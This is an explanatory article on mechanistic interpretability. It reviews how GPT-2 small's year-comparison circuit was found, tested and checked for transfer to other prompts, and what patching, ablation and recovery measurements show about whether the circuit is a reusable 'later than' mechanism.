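# Reusable circuits in language models: testing whether a year-comparison mechanism is a general building block

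## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to reuse one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its predictions are good. This process, rather than a programmer, produces the procedures the model uses to continue a date or pick the right name at the end of a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those procedures from the numbers.

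Researchers in this field usually look for a circuit, which is a small set of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that is causally responsible for one behaviour. They have traced circuits for deliberately narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. The question of reuse is whether the parts that carry out one task also carry out others, and whether they do so because they perform some general operation, such as "later than".

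### The parts of a model

A language model given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common strings get their own token, and the model splits rarer ones into several. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) explains that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, splits 1732 into "17" and "32". The natural next token after this prompt is therefore another two-digit number.

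Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, at its own position in the prompt. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model's layers turn this vector into a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn takes the sum as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Because layers only add to the stream, a late layer can use what an early layer added without the layers in between having to pass it on.

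Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, at the final "17", a head can bring in information about the "32" several words back. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the information at a single position and has no access to the others, so an MLP block at the end of the prompt can use the start year only if a head has already moved it there. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Most papers describe circuits in terms of heads and whole MLP blocks. These are coarse units, since a single MLP block contains thousands of neurons.

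After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a part of the model that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They therefore prefer to score a model by the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

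### Patching and ablation

Researchers find out which parts of a model matter by changing them and watching the output. The basic technique is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* as three runs of the model. For the year prompt, the first run would use the clean prompt, with 1732, and researchers would save the output of every component. The second would use a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as 1701 in place of 1732, and they would measure how much worse the answer is when judged as a completion of the 1732 prompt. The third would use the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's output overwritten by the value saved from the clean run. If the answer improves, that component carries information about the start year that the rest of the model uses.

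Patching finds the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that process the language. Similarly, swapping 1732 for 1701 will not reveal the parts that make the model predict a year at all, because both prompts should be completed with a year. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a token with a similar one and adding random noise to the original, and the two methods identified different heads for the name-choosing task.

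A patched component affects everything after it, so activation patching cannot tell a direct effect from one that runs through a third part. Path patching can. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, break it into four runs. With one component as the sender and a later one as the receiver, and with the year prompt in place of their own sentences:

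1. Run the 1701 prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run the 1732 prompt and do the same.
3. Run the 1732 prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its 1701 value. Hold every later component at its saved 1732 output, except the receiver, which recomputes. Save the receiver's new output.
4. Run the 1732 prompt once more, replace only the receiver's output with that new value, and measure the change in the logits.

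Any change in the fourth run comes from the sender's effect on the receiver. In practice, Merullo and colleagues hold only the attention heads fixed and let the MLP blocks recompute, so they still count an effect that passes through an MLP block as direct.

Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a corrupted prompt. Using zero can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task, because if a head's output is normally far from zero, later layers may receive an input unlike any in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the models that score other models' answers, still offers zero ablation, but for cases where no contrasting pair of prompts exists.

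### Sufficiency and necessity

Once researchers have a candidate circuit they test it as a whole. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks; GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between them. They run the clean prompt, but along every connection outside the circuit they send the value from the corrupted run. Each component then receives

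input = sum over incoming connections of [ i × z + (1 − i) × z′ ]

where i is 1 for a connection inside the circuit and 0 for one outside, z is what the upstream component puts out on the current run, and z′ is what it put out on the corrupted prompt. Sufficiency is how much of the behaviour survives this treatment. To compare tasks with different scales, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov normalise it:

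recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A recovery of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores 0.8 on clean prompts and −0.4 on corrupted ones, and that the circuit scores 0.5. Recovery is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. Simply dividing the circuit's score by the model's would give 62.5%. Papers use both measures (the 2023 study of the year task uses the simple ratio), so their percentages are not always on the same scale. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. Some heads make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can outscore the full model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov aimed for circuits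 with 1 to 2% of the model's connections and a recovery of at least 85%.

To test whether a circuit is necessary, researchers run the reverse experiment. They corrupt the circuit, leave the rest of the model clean, and measure how much of the behaviour is lost. Removing any large set of parts will do some harm, so a fair test needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the damage from removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

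A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy cases. If a late component needs both of two earlier ones, corrupting either breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If it needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting just one does no harm. Real models have something like the second case in backup heads, which take over when another head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that normally produced the whole effect looked less than a third as important as it was.

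### Why reuse matters

All this is a lot of work for one sentence template. Merullo and colleagues worry that if a model handles every task differently, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. In GPT-2 Medium, they found that a task about choosing between names and a task about the colours of objects share 25 of the 32 most important heads, or 78%. They also note that tasks don't always share heads like this. The year circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially no heads or behaviours in common with the name circuit in that model.

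That was an early result on an old model, and later work has made it harder to interpret. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five newer models and found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks overlap heavily, even between unrelated tasks such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. At this level of detail, the pessimistic view that each task has its own separate circuit looks wrong. But if nearly all circuits overlap, we learn little about two particular tasks from finding that theirs do.

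Reuse also matters for correcting a model's mistakes. Some methods edit the parts that produce a mistake, which takes more work if every fact needs its own circuit search. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that 200 circuits for different facts in GPT-2 Large overlap much more than random sets of the same size, and proposes using earlier circuits as a starting point for later edits. But an edit to a shared part affects every ability that depends on it. Li and Subramani raise this concern about methods that rewrite whole weight matrices, though they think it applies less to methods that shift a model's activity along one chosen direction.

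### Five claims that "reuse" can stand for

When someone reports that a circuit is general, they may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The model shows the same behaviour on two tasks.
2. The circuits for the two tasks contain the same parts.
3. Both tasks causally need those parts.
4. The parts do the same work in both tasks.
5. The parts also do that work on a kind of input that nobody used to find them.

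Evidence for one of these is easy to mistake for evidence for the next.

A model might complete year spans using patterns it absorbed from dates in history books, and rank plain numbers using a different mechanism. Its behaviour on both tasks would still look like a grasp of "greater than". *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) describes something similar in models that take both images and text, which use different mechanisms for the same task depending on the format.

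Researchers usually measure how much two circuits share by overlap, the fraction of parts they have in common. A part can be in both circuits without both tasks needing it. Fast methods for finding circuits estimate a part's importance instead of testing it, and few researchers claim that their circuit is the smallest one that works. Li and Subramani found such a case in Boolean logic. The same components appeared across examples, and many of them also appeared in other tasks' circuits, but removing them hurt the model's performance on Boolean logic only slightly more than removing a random set did.

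Most of the difficulty is in showing that the parts both tasks need also do the same work in each. A part may be so basic that every task needs it, so sharing it reveals nothing specific to these two. Or a single head or MLP block may hold several unrelated features, with each task using a different one. Even a fixed head can change its role with the instruction. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models the same three facts about which points in a small graph have arrows between them, and asked either whether a two-step path existed or whether a direct arrow did. In one model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and reversed the sign of its influence on another. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also describes heads whose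 output depends on the task. Heads common to two phrasings of one task write the same output for both, while a head common to two different tasks often writes a different output for each.

Two tasks may also share a computation other than the one being studied. Tasks answered "yes" or "no" both need components that produce those answers, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges that its comparison cannot separate shared weighing of evidence from shared handling of the answer. The same problem arises with year spans and number sequences, since both end in a digit token. Interchange interventions provide a more precise test. Researchers move an internal state from one prompt to another and check whether the output changes as a stated algorithm predicts.

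Finally, parts that do the same work on every input tested so far can still fail on a new kind of input. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result is evidence only about the prompts tested. A head that brings forward "32" may respond only to two-digit tokens, in which case it would not respond to "thirty-two" or "March".

From here on, "primitive" means a part of a model that carries out one operation for many kinds of input. A "later than" primitive would take a year, a plain number, a number word or a month as its starting point and raise the logits of values that come after it in order. The part might be a head, an MLP block or a group of neurons within an MLP block. For it to count as a primitive, the last of the five claims must hold for it on inputs that were not used to find it.

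## How does GPT-2 small compare years?

Hanna and colleagues published their account of the year circuit in 2023. They studied GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, because its size made it practical to test every head and MLP block one at a time. The model can do very little mathematics, so they needed a mathematical task it could manage. They chose "greater than", worded as it might appear in an ordinary sentence.

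### The year-span task

Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century digits and YY is the last two digits of the start year. If the start year is 1732, any two-digit token above 32 is a correct answer. The noun comes from a pool of 120 words for things that can last, such as "dynasty", "pilgrimage" or "coma".

GPT-2's vocabulary restricts which years the task can use. Common years, including multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century, are single tokens. The model could in principle write "00" after "17", but 1700 is always a single token in training text, so that pair never appears there. The researchers therefore left out every single-token year. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start year in each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. YY then runs from 02 to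 98. These choices keep the experiment clean but narrow, because the start year and the answer are always two-digit tokens and the century never changes.

The researchers score the model in two ways. With p(y) as the probability of the two-digit token y:

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Both scores run from −1 to 1, and the paper gives them as percentages. The probability difference measures how much more probability goes to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that ignored the start year and always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for every start year except 98, because it would give no probability to the years on either side of YY. Even a good model will have a low cutoff sharpness, because its probability is split among many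 right answers. A model that spread all its probability evenly over the next 17 years would score about 6%.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Results varied a good deal between prompts, with standard deviations of 19.3 and 7.2 percentage points, but the model's top answer was always right. Its probabilities drop again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because it has learned roughly how long wars and dynasties last. Its output therefore reflects both the order of the years and their typical distance apart.

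### Searching backwards from the answer

To find the parts responsible, the researchers used path patching with a corrupted copy of each prompt, in which 01 replaces YY. Nearly every year in a century comes after 01. If a part that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 receives 1701 instead, it will also raise the probability of the years from 1702 to 1732, and the probability difference will fall.

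The search starts at the logits and works back towards the input, patching one component at a time at each step, on a smaller set of 490 prompts. GPT-2 small's layers are numbered from 0 to 11, so MLP 11 is in the last layer, and "head 9.1" means head 1 in layer 9.

1. They patched each component's direct path to the logits. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1.
2. They patched the paths that reach the logits through MLP 11. It relies mostly on the three MLP blocks before it.
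3. They patched the paths through MLP 10, both straight to the logits and by way of MLP 11. It relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
4. They did the same for MLP 9, which relies mostly on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
5. They did the same for MLP 8, and found six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

The circuit for comparing years has four MLP blocks and seven attention heads. Two of its components, head 9.1 and MLP 9, also appear in work on how the model continues sequences.

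A conference poster by Hanna and colleagues lists an eighth head, 6.1. According to the appendix to their paper, 6.1 was not in the original circuit and appeared only when they tried a different kind of prompt. The list of seven heads matches the published search, so from here on "the year circuit" means those seven heads and MLPs 8 to 11.

The count matters most to people who use the circuit as an answer key. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, judge automatic search methods partly by how well they identify the heads in three circuits that other researchers found by hand, including this one. Their method averages 97% on a scale where 50% is chance. If two versions of the answer key differ by one head, such a score will shift a little.

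### What each part does

The heads copy the start year to the last position of the prompt, where the MLP blocks can use it. From that position, they attend to the YY token. The researchers examined what the heads write there using the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the same matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. This shows which tokens would score highest if the output went straight to the end of the model. For these heads, the top token is YY itself. When the start year is 1732, that token is "32", which is a wrong answer, so the heads aren't comparing years.

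The captions of the plots for this step name heads 7.11 and 8.10, neither of which is in the circuit. These are probably typos for 7.10 and 8.11.

The researchers also traced where the heads get their information. At the position of "32", MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 build the representation of the year that the later heads read. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what information it copies from them. Computing the values from the 1701 input completely disrupted the circuit, whereas doing the same for the queries and keys reduced performance by only 15%. The circuit therefore depends much more on the information the heads copy than on small changes in where they attend.

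The comparison happens in the MLP blocks. The logit lens shows that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of exactly the years after YY, for every start year. MLP 11 raises only about the first 50 years after YY, which limits how long the event can last. MLP 8's output varies with the start year but has no cutoff between earlier and later years.

If MLP 8 doesn't directly raise the logits of the right answers, it must matter through its effect on later components. To check this, the researchers corrupted its direct path to the logits and, in a separate run, its paths through the later MLP blocks. They did the same for MLPs 9 and 10.

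| Block | Drop in performance when the direct path receives 1701 | Drop when the paths through later MLP blocks receive 1701 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 comes last, so it can only affect the output directly. Each successive MLP acts less through later layers and more directly on the output, although the paper doesn't establish what MLP 8 does to the year information before later layers use it.

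MLPs 9, 10 and 11 build up the "later than" comparison together, and no single component computes it alone. Two of the three get much of their input from the blocks before them. A claim that another task reuses the comparison therefore has to be about the whole group, because finding one of these MLPs in another circuit isn't enough to support it.

### Testing the circuit as a whole

In the sufficiency test, where only the circuit received the true prompt, the researchers measured a probability difference of 72.7%, which the paper gives as 89.5% of the full model's score (the rounded figures give 89.0%). Cutoff sharpness was 8%, higher than in the full model. When they extended the circuit back to the input tokens, including the early MLP blocks and heads, the probability difference was still 71.5%.

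Corrupting the circuit instead brought the probability difference down to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. A negative difference would be expected if the circuit were still working but using the wrong start year. Given 1701, it raises the probability of years early in the century, most of which are too early for the real prompt. If the circuit had stopped working, the difference might have been near zero.

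The researchers also tested other circuits of similar size in similar parts of the model. Circuits that shared no heads or shared no MLP blocks with the year circuit had no route from the start year to the answer, and they scored very low. Among circuits with at least one route, the score rose with each additional shared component, and MLP blocks raised it most.

Two other groups have measured the circuit again, and the main result has held up. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a re-implementation scored 72% on prompts where the full model scored 84%. The paper's automatic search also found a path with the same outline, from MLP 0 through heads in the middle layers to the late MLP blocks. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which counts nine heads in the circuit, reports 71.3%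 against 77.0% for the full model. The circuit keeps about 86% of the full model's score in the first case and 93% in the second, one below the original figure and one above it. The sharper cutoff didn't reappear in the 2024 measurements, where the circuit and the full model were almost equal at about 5.5%, so that detail is not safe to rely on.

### Inside MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct path from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits, one neuron at a time. Most of the patches made almost no difference, so MLP 10's direct contribution to the year comparison comes from a small minority of its neurons.

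Each neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation, a single number that depends on the prompt, and adds the result to the residual stream. Seen through the logit lens, the vector is a pattern of raised and lowered years. The activation makes this pattern stronger or weaker but can't change its shape. A single neuron therefore can't make the comparison, which needs a different shape for each start year. For example, 1740 should be raised when the start year is 1732 and lowered when it is 1750.

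The most important neurons behave differently from one another. One raises the scores of late years whatever the start year is. Another contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for all the others. A third lowers the scores of all years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, when few correct answers remain. Yet the summed contributions of the top ten neurons roughly separate later years from earlier ones, and those of the top 100 or 200 do so more clearly.

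An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose there are only four possible answers, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and three neurons with these fixed patterns:

| Neuron | Fixed effect on 10, 20, 30, 40 | Activation, start year 15 | Activation, start year 25 | Activation, start year 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, −2, +2, +3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, +2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, −2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
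| **Sum** | | −3, **+2, +2, +3** | −3, −2, **+2, +3** | −3, −2, −2, **+3** |

For a start year of 15, neuron A adds −2 to the effect on 20 and neuron B adds 2 × 2, for a total of +2. Neuron A always favours later answers, B can only raise 20, and C can only lower 30. No single neuron compares years, but for each start year their total effect switches from negative to positive in the right place.

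A known weakness of the logit lens is that it skips the step where the model rescales its final vector, so the researchers repeated the neuron analysis by patching the neurons' direct paths and recording the change in the logits. The patterns differed only in size. The researchers studied MLP 10 most closely but report that the other MLP blocks also spread the operation over many neurons.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later studied the same block, MLP 10, using a transcoder. A transcoder is a stand-in for an MLP block, trained to reproduce its output using a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. The MLP 10 features that varied most across year prompts got their strongest input from MLP 0 features for two-digit numbers, by way of head 9.1. This supports the route from the number token through a head to the comparison. It also gives the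 link between 9.1 and MLP 10 a larger role than the original search did, since that search found 9.1 mainly through the head's connection to MLP 9 and its direct effect on the logits.

### A comparison or a lookup table?

If the circuit computes an order, it should use some representation of the order of the years, and GPT-2 small has one. The researchers took one prompt for each of the 97 start years and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted along the top two directions, the inputs to MLP 8 lie in order of start year, increasing clockwise. The outputs of head 7.10 do too, but those of 7.8, a head outside the circuit, don't. Most of this order is already in the embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer runs, so the heads seem to pass the order along rather than create it. In the embeddings,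 however, the years 02 to 09 are separate from the rest.

When the researchers tested whether the model uses it, removing the directions they had found made little difference to performance. They then tried LEACE, a method that erases from a set of vectors everything a linear readout could use to recover a given piece of information, here YY. After they erased YY from the output of the heads, the probability difference was still 64.7%, compared with 81.7% for the untouched model.

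This is surprising because the MLP blocks must get the start year from somewhere, and corrupting the heads' values had broken the isolated circuit. The information may travel in a form that a linear method can't erase. Or it may reach the MLP blocks by routes outside the circuit, which the sufficiency test had cut off but this experiment left open. Hanna and colleagues say only that the ordered representation may not fully explain the behaviour. In any case, the circle of years in the plot is not good evidence that the model compares years by their positions on it.

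GPT-2 small could therefore still be using a lookup table, which would need only 97 entries. The heads would pass "32" to the MLP blocks, which would make the years stored in training as coming after 32 more likely, without using a general rule for order. The neuron analysis can't rule this out, since sums of fixed patterns can store a table as easily as they can carry out a comparison. In the invented example, neuron B is active when the start year is 15, but nothing in the example encodes that 20 comes before 30.

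The two readings predict different results for new inputs. A table indexed by two-digit tokens would have no entry for "March", but a real comparison might extend to months if something first put them in order.

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. Even if it only retrieves stored answers, it first has to detect that the prompt calls for a later number and find the right number to start from. It also activates on several other prompts, including some where it shouldn't. Their wording has become more cautious, as the abstract published with the conference proceedings calls the mechanism "complex but general", while the latest version of the paper drops "but general".

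More recent evidence gives the lookup reading some support. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the same task in GPT-2 small with cross-layer transcoders, a 2025 variant whose features can write to all later layers. Goodfire picked out the most influential features for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then varied the start year. One feature affected the output only when the start year was 11, and another only for start years from 6 to 14. A third raised years above about 60 more or less regardless of the start year. Another favoured small numbers when the start year was below 27, the opposite of what the task needs. Goodfire says the narrowest features look more like lookups for special cases than the neurons in the original study did.

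This evidence is weaker because the features come from a trained imitation of the MLP blocks, which may divide the computation differently from the blocks themselves. The team chose the features using a single prompt with the start year 11, so features tied to 11 were likely to turn up. The narrow features also look less narrow in ordinary text. The one that responded only to 11 in the year prompts is active before many numbers under 30, in timestamps and technical specifications as well as dates. Another feature, which makes years above about 15 more likely, is active before the largest number in lists of prices, percentages and measurements. This is hard to reconcile with a table that only contains years.

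## Does the year circuit work outside its original sentence?

Hanna and colleagues also tried the year circuit on other prompts in the same format, where each prompt stops partway through a number and GPT-2 small must supply the last two digits. When the model's answers leaned towards larger numbers, the researchers traced the parts of the model responsible and repeated the sufficiency test with the year circuit. They call this analysis primarily qualitative and say a full answer would take a closer comparison of circuits than they attempted.

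In the table, YY stands for two digits that vary from prompt to prompt.

| Prompt | Sensible answer | GPT-2 small's answer | Recovery with the year circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Above YY | Above YY | 98.8% |
| The price range of a luxury good, from 17YY dollars to 17… | Above YY | Above YY | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Above YY | Above YY | 67.8% (90.3% with three more parts) |
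| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Below YY | Spread evenly around YY | Other parts at work |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | Exactly 05 | Often the last number plus one | Other parts at work |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Above YY | YY itself | Other parts at work |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
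| A short list of numbers in random order | Anything | Mostly above the last number | Year circuit at work, no figure |

### Where the circuit transfers

The model's probability difference is at least 69% on the "started … ended" sentence, the price range and the rising list. Path patching finds much the same parts as before, in much the same roles.

The "started … ended" sentence is a close paraphrase of the original, so good recovery is expected. Recovery is 98.8%, compared with 89.5% for the original sentence, but the paper calls the new figure "loss recovery" without defining the term, so the two numbers may not be on the same scale.

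The price range is a bigger change because it contains no dates, only prices for goods such as necklaces, fridges and plants. A circuit that only stored facts about how long wars and dynasties last would be of little use here. However, the paper reports this result inconsistently. The main text gives 88.9% recovery for prices, while the appendix gives more than 90% for both this prompt and the "started … ended" one. The caption to the plot of the model's answers also replaces the price range with a different sentence, "The [noun] happened in 17YY. Some years later, it is now the year 17". It is therefore unclear which sentence some of the figures describe, although recovery is close to 90% either way.

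For the rising list, the year circuit alone is not enough. MLP 8 also relies on MLP 7, which in turn relies on heads 7.11 and 6.1. Adding these three parts raises recovery to 90.3%. The paper doesn't say what they do. The list has five numbers, while the original sentence has one start year, so the added parts may help the model select the last number, but nobody has tested this.

The 67.8% is the better measure of transfer, because the researchers chose the three extra parts by looking at the list task, so the 90.3% describes a circuit fitted to lists. They also don't report how much three other parts from the same layers would have added. Still, the whole year circuit is active on the list, which suggests that the model makes the same comparison using a slightly different set of inputs.

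### Where the model doesn't use it

The model gave odd answers to the descending list, the list with a fixed step and "17YY is smaller than 17", and Hanna and colleagues found that it relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLP blocks for them. The appendix shows the model's answers to these prompts but no patching results, so readers cannot check which heads and blocks it used.

The year circuit would not help with two of these tasks. Continuing a descending list requires a lower number, and GPT-2 small seems to have no working mechanism for "less than". Continuing a list with a fixed step requires one exact number. The model often adds one to the last number instead, even though the step is always larger than one. Adding one is a different operation from picking any later number, which is what the year circuit does.

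"17YY is smaller than 17" is the more informative failure, because any number above YY would be right and the year circuit could supply one. Instead, the model always repeats YY. The heads in the year circuit also write YY, but the researchers report that other heads are involved too, so the failure isn't only due to the MLP blocks not making the comparison.

### Where it misfires

With "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model should give an earlier year but gives a later one. It also gives a higher number with years BC, where the numbers should count down. The "ended … started" sentence is the clearer failure because the BC answer could be read as a year AD, although the event would then last about fifteen centuries.

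The year circuit causes both mistakes. Recovery is above 90% for each, and corrupting the circuit's parts with 01 improves the answers because those parts then also make the early years, which are correct here, more likely.

These mistakes are in some ways better evidence of reuse than the successes. A model that gets two tasks right may have learned a separate mechanism for each, since training rewards right answers to both. It is much less clear why it would learn a separate mechanism for start dates that reliably gives years after the end date. A single "later than" mechanism, activated by the wrong sentence, easily explains the mistake.

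But the misfires also make the successes less impressive. The "started … ended" and "ended … started" prompts differ only in the order of the two verbs, and the model gives later years for both. So its correct answer to the first doesn't show that it used the meaning of "ended". It may only have responded to two dates in one sentence, the second incomplete.

The random lists support the same conclusion. Hanna and colleagues used them to test what the model does when neither a higher nor a lower number is called for. After a short list, most of the model's probability goes to numbers above the last one. As the list gets longer, the share going to lower numbers rises smoothly, reaching 50% at 20 numbers. The year circuit also produces this bias toward higher numbers. Predicting a higher number therefore looks like something of a default for GPT-2 small when it continues a series, and it takes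 a good deal of contrary evidence to weaken it.

The model repeats YY after "is smaller than", so the default doesn't apply everywhere. The circuit is triggered fairly selectively, but not by meaning, since it is active when the correct completion is an earlier year and inactive in a sentence where the correct completion is a higher number.

To judge whether the circuit contains a primitive, it helps to separate the comparison from what triggers it. When the circuit misfires, the MLP blocks still raise the numbers above YY, just as they do in the original sentence, so a misfire isn't evidence against a shared comparison. It does weaken the claim that GPT-2 small can detect when a comparison is needed, and the case for using the circuit to predict the model's behaviour. Someone told that the model has a "greater-than circuit" would wrongly expect it to handle "17YY is smaller than 17".

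In one place, Hanna and colleagues make the stronger claim that their circuit is responsible whenever the model shows this kind of behaviour. They tested only a handful of prompt types, which is little evidence for such a general claim.

### Two digits in, two digits out

In all of these prompts, the model starts from a two-digit token and answers with one. This is a more important limitation than the small number of prompts.

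Whether the prompt describes a war that began in 1732, a necklace that costs at least 1732 dollars, or a list that ends in 1732, the heads can deliver "32" and the MLP blocks can make the endings 33 through 99 more likely. A lookup table with a row for "32" would do this as well as a real comparison, whether the number was a year or a price. The tests therefore show that the circuit can pick up its starting number from several kinds of sentence, but not that it can compare several kinds of quantity. The BC prompt changes the format slightly, using a single 7 in place of the two century digits, but the comparison is still between two-digit endings.

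In one experiment, the researchers removed the final "17" from the original sentence, so the model had to supply the century or a whole year itself. Among its 100 most likely tokens, 94% of the probability went to valid continuations. However, they counted a century as valid if it matched the starting one, so a model that copied "17" would pass. They also didn't trace which parts of the model produced these answers, so the result doesn't show whether the year circuit compares centuries.

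These tests don't include number words or months, which would be more decisive. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) studies both in GPT-2 small, along with numerals, but its task is to continue a sequence, and it looks for its own circuits rather than starting from the year circuit.

### Later tests of the circuit

Since 2023, the year circuit has mostly served as a benchmark for methods that find circuits automatically. Hsu and colleagues, for example, kept the original sentence. With every MLP block left in place, the heads found by hand reached a probability difference of 0.768, and those found by the automatic search reached 0.761. The automatic search found heads that work about as well on the same prompts, but this comparison doesn't test new ones. The hand-found heads in this benchmark also include 6.1, which belongs to the circuit for rising lists, not the original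 one. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses only slightly different wording, "The war lasted from 17YY to 17".

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, kept the original sentence but looked for the cases where the circuit does worst. They paired each of 1,000 true prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, for a million pairs, and let the nouns in the two prompts differ. For each pair they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. It averaged 2.09 for the year circuit, with a maximum of 5.31. The circuit for choosing between names in the same model did much worse, averaging 5.15 with a maximum of 14.64.

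Even in the ten worst cases, the year circuit's top answer was the same as the full model's. These cases are the worst because they pair a start year late in the century, such as 94, with the corrupted 01. The full model then has only a few valid answers, while the corrupted parts favour almost any year. These results are good evidence that the circuit is reliable across nouns and start years, as long as the rest of the sentence stays the same.

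The reliability of a recovery score also depends on what the rest of the model receives during the test. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a 235-connection version of the year circuit and made variants of the same size by swapping some of its components for others. They then compared pairs of variants to check whether a standard score gave the better rank to the one that more often produced a valid year on unseen prompts. The score ranked the worse variant higher in 4.4% of pairs when the rest of the model received activity from other prompts, and in 53.4% when it received zeros. With zeros, the higher-ranked variant was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

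Hanna and colleagues used activity from the 01 prompts, which is close to the more reliable of these two methods. This is mildly reassuring about their transfer figures. Repeating the tests with zeros might give quite different numbers.

Work on other tasks suggests that a circuit can fail when the wording changes. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence patterns when it makes a verb agree with its subject. In one case, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". The probability difference between singular and plural verbs was 0.12 in the full model and −0.22 in the circuit, so the preference reversed. They also studied year comparison, but only with the original wording, so we can't infer from their result whether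 the year circuit would fail in the same way. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes checks on altered prompts and related tasks in its standard evaluation.

The most systematic transfer tests are in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). The researchers made variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and ran it on the other variants. Year comparison was not one of the four tasks. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. For GPT-2 small alone, the counts were 3, 6 and 1.

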